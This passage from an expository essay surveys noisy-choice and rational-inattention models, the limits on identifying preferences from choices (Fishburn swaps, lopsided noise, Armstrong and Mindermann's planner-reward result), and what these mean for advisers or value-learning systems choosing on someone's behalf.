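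| A, B, with C out of reach | 79 | 61 / 39 / – | 60 / 40 / – | 48 / 52 / – |

The pairs suggest the ranking B, A, C. B is further above C than A is, yet frogs made more mistakes between B and C (31%) than between A and C (16%). The model attributes this to A and C being more similar than B and C, with an estimated correlation of 0.95 for A and C and zero for B and C. It puts B's utility well above A's, so it treats the majority choices of A in the last two rows as mistakes by frogs that prefer B.

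The data are about 360 times as likely under the fitted Bayesian probit as under the best random utility model. That ratio somewhat overstates how well the Bayesian probit does, because the model has seven parameters (three utilities, three correlations and the precision) and the table contains only six independent percentages. A harder test was to leave out the last row, fit each model to the rest and predict what frogs would do with C out of reach. The Bayesian probit predicted that 61% would choose A, which is what happened, while the best random utility model predicted 42%. The match is striking, but it is a single prediction from seven parameters fitted to five percentages, so it may be partly luck.

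Natenzon suggests that any rule of thumb that makes frogs choose as if they calculated posterior means could have an evolutionary advantage, though nobody supposes that they do the calculation.

### Paying for information

In the Bayesian probit, a person gets information of fixed quality without effort. But people can often decide how much effort to put into learning about their options. An employer, for example, decides how long to interview a candidate and what to ask. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a person who can find out anything about her options, in any detail, but only with effort.

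The penalty for gathering information depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is. If the possible states have probabilities $P_k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k P_k \log P_k$, which is zero when one state is certain and largest when all the states are equally likely. The penalty is λ for each unit by which she expects the information to reduce the entropy. One justification is that this reduction is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would expect to need. She weighs the penalty against the better choices that the information would allow.

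Matějka and McKay proved that when the true payoffs are $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, her best strategy chooses option $i$ with probability

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

where $P_i^0$ is how often she chooses $i$ on average over all the states she thinks possible. This is the Boltzmann formula with $1/\lambda$ in place of β, weighted toward options that looked good in advance. If she cannot tell the options apart before she investigates, the weights are equal and cancel, leaving the Boltzmann formula exactly.

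This model offers another explanation for the tea drinker's 30 coffees. Suppose that each morning either tea or coffee will suit her better by one unit of utility, and she has to think to work out which. If each drink is better on half of the mornings and $1/\lambda$ is 0.85, she picks the better one 70% of the time. She sometimes picks the worse one because the effort of thinking further would outweigh the expected benefit.

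Her prior matters when one drink is more likely to be better than the other. If tea is better on 34% of mornings, her best strategy is to make tea on 21% of the mornings when tea is better and on 5% of the others. If tea is better on fewer than 30% of mornings, she should always make coffee without thinking about it. Someone who watched her on a morning when tea was better and fitted the unweighted Boltzmann formula would then conclude that she wanted coffee.

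These choices can violate regularity too. Suppose an investor can buy either a share that pays 0 in a recession and 1 in a boom, or a bond that pays ½ in both. She thinks a recession is so likely that she buys the bond without doing any research. If a broker also offers her a contract that pays a large sum in a recession and loses the same sum in a boom, it becomes worthwhile to research what the economy will do. If her research points to a boom, she buys the share, which she would never have bought without the broker's offer.

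Rational inattention also avoids the problem of the second tin of tea. If the chooser knows that both tins hold the same tea, she treats them as one option and drinks tea as often as before.

### What would rule out every such chooser

Entropy is only one way to measure the cost of information. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed that some mistakes cannot be explained by any such cost. They found two conditions that choice data satisfy if and only if some cost of information makes the choices optimal. Testing these conditions requires knowing how often a person makes each choice in each state of the world, how likely each state is, and what each choice is worth in each state.

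One condition, "no improving action switches", requires her to make good use of whatever she has learned. Write $\pi(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ and $P(a\,|\,s)$ for the probability that she chooses $a$ in that state. For every option $a$ that she chooses and every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,P(a\,|\,s)\,[u(a,s) - u(b,s)] \ge 0$$

An experimenter might show someone 50 screens of mostly red dots and 50 of mostly blue dots, and pay her for naming the more common colour. If she says "red" on 30 of the red screens and 35 of the blue ones, blue is the right answer on 35 of the 65 screens she calls red, so she would earn more by saying "blue" on all 65. Ignorance cannot explain this, however hard the information is to get.

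The other condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares problems with different stakes. Suppose a chooser is right 80% of the time when the prize is $1 and 60% of the time when it is $10. Her expected winnings from one problem of each kind are $0.80 + $6.00 = $6.80. If she swapped the attention she gives to the two problems, they would be $0.60 + $8.00 = $8.60. The total cost of attention would be the same, since she would gather the same information overall. So no cost function can make her original allocation of attention optimal.

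A person can pass both tests while making many errors, ignoring easily obtained information and violating regularity. She fails if she attends less closely when more is at stake, or uses her information in a way that predictably makes things worse. The entropy cost is more restrictive. If one option leads to a pen and another to a T-shirt in each of two states, then under Matějka and McKay's formula the ratio between the probabilities of choosing them must be the same in both states, whatever a third option leads to.

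The test depends on knowing how much she values each outcome, which is easy when the outcomes are sums of money. If an observer can choose the utilities freely, anyone's choices pass, because the observer can assign every outcome the same utility, and then no other choice would be better.

### Biases as best responses to noise

Psychologists have used similar reasoning to argue that some well-known biases help people whose thinking is noisy. In 2016 Andrew Howes and colleagues argued that people earn more by comparing options with one another than by judging each one separately, and that the decoy effect is a by-product of these comparisons. Chen, Chang and Howes (2020), in *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their model as an agent that learns by trial and error.

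On each trial the agent faces three gambles, each with a prize and a probability of winning it. The agent can calculate a gamble's expected value, with some random error, or compare two gambles' prizes or probabilities, with some chance of a random answer. Each calculation or comparison carries a small penalty. Choosing the gamble with the highest expected value earns 10 points, and any other choice loses 10.

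An agent that could both calculate and compare earned more than one that could only calculate, and it also showed the decoy effect. Chen and colleagues tested it on four arrangements of gambles from an experiment with people. In three of them, the decoy was worse than one of the two good gambles on both prize and probability, and both the agent and the people favoured that good gamble. In the fourth, a control, the decoy did not single out either good gamble, and neither the agent nor the people showed the effect. The explanation resembles the one for the shop. When gambles are random, as they were during the agent's training, one that beats another on both prize and probability is probably good. The test gambles were not random, because the experimenters had designed the sets.

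In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues apply the idea to how people value money and probability. People tend to act as if the difference between $1 and $2 matters more than the difference between $99 and $100. They also tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so a graph of weight against true probability looks like a backwards S. Juechems and colleagues asked which curves for transforming prizes and probabilities would earn the most for someone who multiplies the two transformed values and then compares two gambles with some noise. They let a computer choose the curves freely, using thousands of pairs of gambles.

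The best curves were straight lines without noise, but with noise both curves bent, stretching differences between small numbers and squeezing those between large ones. This can help a person choose the better gamble despite the noise. For example, if expected values are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the noise parameter is 0.1, a person choosing between gambles worth 0.04 and 0.09 picks the better one 62% of the time. Comparing their square roots, 0.2 and 0.3, raises this to 73%. For gambles worth 0.64 and 0.81, comparing square roots lowers the figure from 85% to 73%. But a prize multiplied by a probability is usually a small number, so close calls are much more common at the low end.

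The theory had one clear success with people. Juechems and colleagues recruited 200 participants online for two experiments and had each make 250 choices between gambles. Half were paid according to how the gamble they chose turned out. The other half always received the expected value of the gamble they chose, so the "probability" was just another number to multiply. As the theory predicted, the second group's choices fitted two simple compressive curves, while the first group's fitted the S-shaped curve better. Noise in reading the numbers could not explain the difference, because both groups saw the same kind of display.

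But noise alone does not produce the S-shaped curve. Juechems and colleagues had to add a taste for predictable outcomes, which multiplies a gamble's expected value by $1 - H$, where $H$ is its entropy. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. The compressive curves that noise produces are close to power functions, which cannot reverse the ranking because dividing both probabilities by four reduces both gambles' values in the same proportion. The taste for predictability reverses it with no noise at all. In the first pair, the certain $3,000 scores 3,000 and the $4,000 gamble about 1,600. In the second, the $4,000 gamble scores about 400 and the $3,000 gamble about 330. The model therefore gets the most famous part of the pattern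 from a preference it assumes, not from noise.

The result also depends on where the noise enters and how it is distributed. Juechems and colleagues report that uniform noise, or noise in reading the numbers rather than comparing the gambles, leads to different optimal curves. Their theory does not explain why losses weigh more than equal gains, or why people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

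### Priors that fit the bias

A modeller who can choose the prior has even more freedom. Ahmad and Yu (2015), in *A Rational Model for Individual Differences in Preference Choice*, describe a professor choosing between two foreign applicants, one with a test score of 290 and a grade of 90, the other with 300 and 80. When a third applicant appears with a grade of 130, the professor realises that 10 points of grade are not much of an advantage and shifts toward the applicant with the better test score.

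In Ahmad and Yu's model, people use the options on offer to learn how the market trades one quality against another. The model reproduces the decoy effect because people infer that a product that is poor on one quality would probably not be on sale unless the market valued its other quality highly. It also reproduces the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes a middling one more popular. An earlier version implied that everyone with enough experience would end up with the same tastes, so Ahmad and Yu added a personal trade-off between the qualities, which people learn by consuming things, and a weight that determines how much each person follows the market.

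Some evidence still goes the wrong way. The model implies that people who know little about a market should be the most susceptible to decoys, but in some studies the effect is weaker among inexperienced consumers. There is also the phantom decoy, an option slightly better than one of the others but unavailable. People shift toward the option it resembles, whereas Ahmad and Yu's model predicts that they will shift away from it. Natenzon's list of rankings gives the same wrong answer. If all she knows is that C beats A, then B beats A in two of the three remaining rankings, so someone who can't have C should take B. (The frogs' unreachable call was worse than A, so it did not test this.)

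A standard result in decision theory is that, with finitely many options and states, an option is best under some belief exactly when no other option, or random mixture of options, beats it in every state. An observer who may assign any prior beliefs to the chooser can therefore justify any choice except a dominated one. For example, the half-asleep tea drinker who always takes the tin at the front is rational if she believes that the front tin is always the better one.

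Choices of dominated options are harder to explain by uncertainty. Matějka and McKay note that a rationally inattentive person never chooses an option she knows to be worse in every state, however hard information is to get, but the Boltzmann formula gives every option some chance of being chosen. Someone who takes a lottery ticket paying $9 or $7 over one paying $10 or $8 can be rational only if she did not know which was which, perhaps because reading the tickets was too much trouble. This could reasonably explain an occasional slip. But if she knows that each ticket is equally likely to be on either side, she should take the worse one no more than half the time.

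This defence is harder to make for the Linda problem, because people can read both descriptions in full. To prefer the bet on the feminist bank teller, the chooser would have to believe that Linda might be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller, which has zero probability under any prior that obeys the laws of probability.

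## What choices alone cannot reveal

No amount of data would settle some disagreements about how to interpret choices. An observer could know exactly how often the tea drinker picks each drink from every possible menu and still not know how her tastes vary, which drink has the higher utility for her on average, or whether she is even trying to get what she wants. In statistical terms, none of these three is identifiable from choices without further assumptions, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it uniquely.

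### The tastes behind a random utility model

If choices pass the Block-Marschak test, some distribution of rankings fits them, but often many distributions do. Imagine two towns, each with a café that sells tea, coffee, juice and cocoa. Every customer has a fixed ranking, best drink first:

| | Half of the customers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First town | tea, coffee, juice, cocoa | coffee, tea, cocoa, juice |
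| Second town | tea, coffee, cocoa, juice | coffee, tea, juice, cocoa |

Sales are the same in both towns, whatever the cafés stock. When tea and coffee are both available, half the customers buy tea and half buy coffee. When only one of them is available, everyone buys it. When neither is, juice and cocoa sell equally well. But when tea and coffee run out, tea lovers in the first town want juice, while those in the second want cocoa. A waiter who remembers who ordered tea yesterday therefore can't learn from the sales figures which of the two to offer them instead.

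Peter Fishburn published an example of this kind in 1998. It works by cutting two rankings at the same place and swapping the lower parts, which requires at least two options above the cut and two below. With only three options, no such swap is possible, and the choice probabilities determine the probability of every ranking. Turansick (2021) shows that swaps like Fishburn's are essentially the only way uniqueness fails.

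Such swaps are hard to rule out, though, because trembles and Gumbel shocks both give every ranking some probability. With four or more options, some of those rankings always allow a swap, so more than one distribution fits the choices.

As options are added, the number of possible rankings grows much faster than the number of independent choice probabilities available to identify their shares. With four options, the choice probabilities across all possible menus contain 17 independent numbers, and there are 24 rankings. With ten options, there are 4,097 independent numbers and 3,628,800 rankings. An economist can restore a unique answer by excluding some rankings in advance, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that the share of rankings such a model can keep falls rapidly towards zero as options are added. *Irrational Random Utility Models* shows that the ambiguity extends further if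 some people may be irrational.

### Lotteries

Preferences over lotteries are easier to recover if everyone maximizes expected utility. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that, in that case, choice probabilities fit at most one distribution of preferences. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof, which is almost immediate with only three prizes.

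Let the prizes be $0, $10 and $100, and set the utility of $0 to 0 and that of $100 to 1. A person's attitude to risk is then a single number $u$, the utility of $10. Suppose people choose between a certain $10 and a gamble that pays $100 with probability $t$ and $0 otherwise. The share who take the gamble is the share with $u$ below $t$, so varying $t$ from 0 to 1 traces out the whole distribution of $u$.

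With more prizes, several utilities are unknown, and the observer needs their joint distribution. Choices between suitable lotteries reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and by the Cramér-Wold theorem, these distributions determine the joint distribution.

Fishburn's swap fails here because the order of the top lotteries in an expected-utility ranking determines the order of the bottom ones. If someone prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when both come with the same added chance of winning nothing.

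But many people violate this rule, for example when dividing both chances of winning by four reverses their choice between $3,000 and $4,000. Lin therefore examined three more permissive theories, assuming in each that people prefer more money to less:

| Theory | How it departs from expected utility | Do choices determine the distribution of preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment aversion | Prizes above the lottery's overall value count differently from prizes below it | Yes |
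| Weighted expected utility | Each prize has a weight that multiplies its probability | With three prizes, but not with four or more |
| Betweenness | A mixture of two lotteries need only rank between them | No |

The counterexample for betweenness is a geometric version of the two cafés example. Two people agree about which lotteries are exactly as good as the middle prize, and these lotteries form a line. They disagree about the lotteries above and below it. Swapping their preferences below the line produces two new people with the same combined choice probabilities as the original pair.

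The number of parameters a theory adds doesn't explain when uniqueness holds. Lin notes that uniqueness also holds for maxmin expected utility, a theory of choice under unknown probabilities in which a person's preferences depend on an infinite-dimensional set of beliefs. What makes a theory identifiable is still an open question.

Even where uniqueness holds, it holds only within the theory that the observer has assumed. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, constructed a population in which nobody maximizes expected utility, yet whose choice probabilities match those of a population in which everyone does. With three lotteries on offer, drawn as the corners of a triangle, the probability of choosing one depends only on the angle at its corner. If the angle is α degrees, the probability is

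$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{180}\right)$$

The construction only works if some people prefer the worse prizes, which would be odd if the prizes were money. Still, it means that choices can pass every test of random expected utility even if no one making them obeys expected utility.

More informative data can help. If the waiters asked each customer two questions, one about tea and coffee and one about juice and cocoa, they could tell the two towns apart from the answers. This is harder with one person whose tastes change, because that person would have to answer both questions while in the same mood.

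### Majority choices and lopsided noise

All the distributions that fit the café's sales at least have the same share of customers who prefer tea to coffee. But they don't include how strong those preferences are, and without that information, choosing what the majority chose may mean choosing the wrong option.

Suppose that the momentary difference in utility between A and B is +1 with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3. The chooser takes A whenever the difference is positive, which is 70% of the time. But the average difference is

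$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-5) = -0.8$$

so B has the higher utility on average. In the usual form of a random utility model, her fixed utility for B is 0.8 higher than for A, and noise with a mean of zero adds 1.8 to the difference in A's favour 70% of the time and 4.2 in B's favour 30% of the time.

If the noise consists of moods, she chose correctly every time, although she should take B if she ever has to commit to one option permanently. If it consists of errors, she always wants B and usually picks A by mistake. An observer who sees only that she picks A 70% of the time could just as well suppose that the two differences are +5 and −1, which gives a weighted average of +3.2 and makes A much better than B.

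Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, state the general result, which they describe as well known among specialists but rarely spelled out. Without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. The common rule that a noisy chooser picks the better option more than half the time depends on assuming that the noise is symmetric, so that errors of a given size are equally likely in either direction. (Response times can sometimes take the place of that assumption.)

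Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a certain $1 and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. Her utility for $m$ dollars is $m^a$, where $a$ varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the gamble only when $a$ is above 1, which is 40% of the time, yet its average utility is about 0.05 higher than that of the certain $1. This is because the gamble is much better for her when she feels adventurous and only somewhat worse when she feels cautious.

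This example also shows that average utility depends on how utilities are scaled in each mood. The formula gives $1 a utility of 1 in every mood. If her utilities are rescaled so that $20 has a utility of 1 in every mood instead, none of her choices change, but the certain $1 now has the higher average utility, by about 0.05. To say which option she prefers on average, an observer has to decide how to compare the strength of her feelings across moods, and her choices contain no information about that.

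Assumptions about noise can also determine which theory does best in a statistical comparison. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Buschena and Zilberman in which expected utility did worse than rival theories when the noise was assumed to be equally large in every choice. When the noise was allowed to differ between choices, the rivals did no better than expected utility on the same data.

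The same freedom exists in models of games. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, which adds a random shock to each player's payoff from each action. Players take the action with the highest total, and everyone correctly anticipates how often the others take each action. The model fits the results of many experiments that Nash equilibrium, which has no noise, does not fit.

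Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that a good fit by this model may mean very little. If researchers can choose the distribution of the shocks, the model fits any behaviour that gives every action some chance of occurring, in any finite game in which players choose once and simultaneously. This is true even if the shocks must average zero and either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action, though in the second case they may be correlated.

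Their proof for two actions uses the same kind of lopsided noise as the example above. Suppose one action pays a player $1 less than the other, and she takes the worse one 90% of the time. This fits a model in which the worse action gets a shock of +$1.50 with probability 0.9 and −$13.50 with probability 0.1, and the better action gets no shock. The shocks average zero, and the worse action has the higher total payoff exactly 90% of the time. The argument doesn't depend on having opponents, so it also applies to someone choosing alone. An observer who doesn't know her payoffs therefore learns nothing about them from her choices in a single situation, however many times she faces it.

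Stronger assumptions make the model testable again. If the shocks are independent and identically distributed, the action with the higher expected payoff must be more common. Most applications go further and use the Boltzmann formula with a single β for all choices. Researchers can also assume that the distribution of shocks stays the same when payoffs change. An action must then become more common when only its payoff rises. The Block-Marschak test similarly assumes that the distribution of utilities stays the same when the menu changes.

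Whether noise stays the same is an empirical question. Haile and colleagues mention one formal test that rejected a fixed noise distribution, and note that most studies estimate a new noise parameter for each version of a game. This makes the model more flexible, so its success is weaker evidence that people choose as it describes.

### Planners and rewards

Random utility models assume that people choose the option with the highest utility at the time, where utility includes any noise. Without that assumption, people's choices don't rule out any preferences.

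Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. A planner-reward pair is compatible with her policy $\pi$ if

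$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Watching her for longer would therefore add nothing.

They then prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy $\pi$ and reward function $R$, we can define a planner $p$ that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so $p(R) = \pi$. If the tea drinker makes coffee after every bad night and tea after every good one, her policy is compatible with loving both drinks, hating both, or having a goal unrelated to drinks.

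Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The planner always returns $\pi$, and the reward is zero for everything. She wants nothing and acts from habit.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
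- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. She always does what she least wants to do.

There is also a mirror image of any pair, including the one that her friends would accept. Perhaps she wants to be alert in the day and to sleep well at night, but underestimates how long coffee keeps her awake. Call this pair $(p, R)$, and define a new planner $-p$ that treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

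$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

In the reversed pair, she wants to be drowsy all day and awake all night, but she is bad at achieving this in exactly the way that produces her actual behaviour.

In ordinary life, too, different beliefs can lead people with opposite preferences to make the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, but she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two motives assign opposite rewards to the same outcome, but each leads her to call when paired with a different way of judging Bob's hand.

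Her other choices, such as what she does when she can see his cards, might help reveal her motive. But using them this way means assuming that she acts sensibly on what she sees, which is an assumption about her planner.

To measure what is at stake, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the difference between the best result that a given reward function allows and the result that a policy achieves. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to an assistant that has no idea which reward function is the right one. For any policy $\pi$ that the assistant follows,

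$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

so some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. A single cup shows where the half comes from. If tea might be worth 1 and coffee −1, or the other way round, an assistant that always serves tea risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to 1 in either case, and no other rule has a better worst case.

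The bound describes the worst case over all possible reward functions, including implausible ones such as wanting the kitchen flooded. It shows that observing choices alone can't guarantee that an assistant will do better than the bound, but it doesn't predict that the assistant will do badly.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. We might hope that this rules out absurd accounts of the tea drinker. Armstrong and Mindermann tested the idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

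Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The reversed pair needs only two changes of sign, so it is about as complex as the original.

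How close depends on the programming language. An object's complexity differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as you like. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the pair that her friends would accept and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps described above add at most a small number of bits, $c$. They derive their results rigorously from that requirement but leave to intuition how small $c$ must be. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

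The value of $c$ matters because, in the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an account's prior weight. Ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold, so if the degenerate pairs were ten bits longer than the sensible one, Occam's razor would strongly favour the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the sensible pair is actually much longer than the degenerate ones, but this part of their case is a conjecture.

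They support it by arguing that a sensible pair must specify the size of every bias in every situation, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for extracting preferences from behaviour. These are reasons to think that a sensible pair is complex, but weaker reasons to think that it is more complex than the policy. The policy is also complicated, and wants and biases might turn out to be the shortest way to describe it.

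If they are, Occam's razor might rule out the degenerate pairs, but the reversed pair would remain. The proof shows only that the reversed pair is about as complex as the original, not which of the two is simpler. Similarly, a program that finds the highest number in a list is about as long as one that finds the lowest.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, according to a proof that Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch. Requiring a simple reward function leaves the pair whose reward is always zero, and requiring a simple planner leaves the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would probably allow hybrids, in which the tea drinker acts from habit in some situations and wants exactly what she does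 in others.

Occam's razor works well in physics, even though physicists could also write down degenerate pairs of laws and starting conditions, such as an empty universe with a law that lists everything that ever happens. The problem of inferring preferences is different because physicists want to predict what will happen, including what would happen if conditions were different, whereas the policy already contains every such prediction about the person. Only the division into wants and mistakes is missing, and better predictions can't settle which division is right if all the candidates predict the same behaviour. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a similar distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we attribute beliefs and desires to things to predict them, whereas the essay's "preference stance" serves to find out what people want so that someone can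 satisfy it.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

In Paul Christiano's "easy goal inference problem", an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The table alone would let a machine imitate the person's decisions, but not improve on them. Christiano considers the problem wide open, even though it is far easier than any that a real system will face.

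Christiano also distinguishes between tasks, which the worst-case bound does not. For a narrow task such as driving across town, people are close to rational and a simple model of error may be good enough. This fits the success of inverse reinforcement learning on Google Maps trips. He doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company. But the view that people drive sensibly and plan cities badly doesn't come from the table of their behaviour either, so even the narrow successes depend on a judgment made in advance.

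Stuart Armstrong argues that assuming people are rational apart from some noise deals with noise but not with bias. He imagines a person who values a keyboard at $25, give or take about $5 of random variation. She is also subject to anchoring, a well-documented bias. If an experimenter first asks about the last two digits of her social security number, her valuation moves a quarter of the way towards that number. With digits of 80 she would offer about $39, and with digits of 20 about $24.

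With noise alone, her offers would average $25. With anchoring, they average about $31 over many random numbers, and the theory that she has a fixed value plus simple noise becomes less and less plausible. Two other theories still fit her offers. In the first, the keyboard is always worth $25 to her and the number distorts her judgment. In the second, she has no bias, and the keyboard's value to her depends on the last number she heard. The two theories use the same formulas and are about equally simple, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish them.

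The second theory explains a bias as varying preferences and makes the same predictions. An observer could reject it by assuming that preferences are simple but biases can be complicated. But some preferences, such as tastes in food and music, are complicated, and the observer would treat much of that detail as error.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs normative assumptions about which behaviour counts as error and which rewards are likely. They point out that people infer one another's wants all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone.

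Armstrong suggests using these shared judgments directly, and gives three cases in which people offer different prices for chocolates:

- They have just heard a high number or a low one.
- The seller is polite or rude.
- The chocolates taste delicious or disgusting.

In all three cases, changing one detail changes the price. Yet almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, while the effect of rudeness is debatable. If people labelled enough cases like these, a system might learn to distinguish biases from preferences roughly as they do.

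This would remove many of the absurd pairs. Nobody who knows the tea drinker thinks she wants to lie awake, so the labels would rule out the reversed pair. They would also rule out the theory that keyboards gain value from social security numbers. But the labels are also human behaviour, so to use them, a system has to assume that people mean what they say about mistakes and are fairly good at spotting them. This replaces a normative assumption about the choosers with one about the judges. The new assumption is probably safer, because people often recognise a bias in others that they miss in themselves.

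Asking people to label their choices as preferences or mistakes helps least where they disagree about what is rational. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, in which people choose between gambles in ways that violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after Slovic and Tversky presented arguments for one of the answers. If a system had asked those people for labels before they heard the arguments, it would have counted a choice as a preference that it would have counted as a mistake afterwards, or the reverse.

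## Why the difference matters when choosing for someone else

A doctor, an employer or a machine that chooses for the tea drinker needs to know whether her 30 cups of coffee were mistakes, because two explanations that predict the same choices can call for opposite kinds of help. An economist who only wants to predict how much coffee people will buy doesn't need to know this.

### One record, two kinds of help

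Take the chooser for whom the difference in utility between A and B is +1 with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3, and set the utility of B at 0. An adviser can let her choose each time, always give her A, or always give her B. Her average utility is then:

| | The draws are her tastes | The draws are misperceptions of a fixed −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Let her choose | 0.70 | −0.56 |
| Always give her A | −0.80 | −0.80 |
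| Always give her B | 0 | 0 |

If the draws are tastes, she takes A on the 70% of occasions when it is worth 1 to her and avoids it otherwise, for an average of 0.7, so the adviser should leave her alone. If they are misperceptions, A is worth −0.8 every time and she still takes it 70% of the time, for an average of −0.56, so the adviser should take A away. Always giving her A because she usually picks it is the worst policy in both cases.

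An adviser who can't tell which account is right might assign the taste account a probability $p$. Letting her choose is then better than always giving her B if $0.7p - 0.56(1-p) > 0$, which means $p$ must be above 0.44.

### The log-sum

Economists who fit the Boltzmann formula usually measure a person's welfare by the expected utility of whichever option comes out on top, with the random shock included. With Gumbel shocks this is easy to calculate. The probability that the highest total is below $z$ is

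$$\prod_j \exp\left(-e^{-(z-\beta U_j)}\right) = \exp\Big(-e^{-z}\sum_j e^{\beta U_j}\Big)$$

which is another Gumbel distribution, shifted to the right by the logarithm of the sum. A Gumbel shock has a mean of about 0.577, so dividing by β gives

$$E\Big[\max_i\,(U_i + \varepsilon_i/\beta)\Big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_j e^{\beta U_j} + \frac{0.577}{\beta}$$

The first term is called the log-sum. The second is the same for every menu, so it drops out when economists compare menus.

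For the tea drinker, with utilities of 2 and 1 and a β of 0.85, the log-sum is 2.42 when she has both drinks and 2 when she has only tea. By this measure, having coffee in the house is worth 0.42 to her each morning. But if the shocks are errors, her average utility with both drinks is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and removing the coffee would raise it by 0.3.

The two measures differ by a simple amount. If $H$ is the entropy of her choice probabilities, then

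$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_j e^{\beta U_j} = \sum_i P(i)\,U_i + \frac{H}{\beta}$$

The log-sum is her average utility plus a bonus for randomness, here 0.72. The bonus makes sense for someone with moods, because the more her moods swing, the more she gains from having a choice. If β fell to 0.1, offering her coffee as well as tea would be worth 6.44 to her. If the swings were errors, the same fall in β would raise the harm from offering coffee from 0.3 to 0.48. Under the log-sum, a second tin of the same tea is also worth 0.82 to someone who had only one, almost as much as the gap in utility between tea and coffee.

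Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, work out what a planner should do if the shocks are errors. People then do better as β rises, on any menu with more than one option. If everyone has the same known preferences, the planner should impose the best option. When preferences differ, imposing one option leaves some people worse off. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer tea by one unit and 30 prefer coffee by one unit. Serving everyone tea leaves each of the 30 coffee lovers one unit worse off, while letting people choose loses one unit whenever someone errs. Free choice is better only if people err less than 30% of the time.

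Manski and Sheshinski give a numerical example in which the best menu does not grow steadily as people become more rational. They also recall Manski's earlier result that if each of two treatments works for half of all patients, and nobody knows how patients choose between them, letting patients choose could cure everyone or no one. They conclude that finding the best paternalistic policy takes knowledge that planners rarely have.

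### Choices that no frame overturns

Some economists have tried to give advice without a full theory of error. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use people's choices themselves as the guide, rather than looking for the objectives behind them. Under their rule, $x$ is better than $y$ for a person if she never picks $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever else is on offer and whatever the frame. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as which option is the default, that may affect what someone picks but that an adviser regards as irrelevant to how good the options are.

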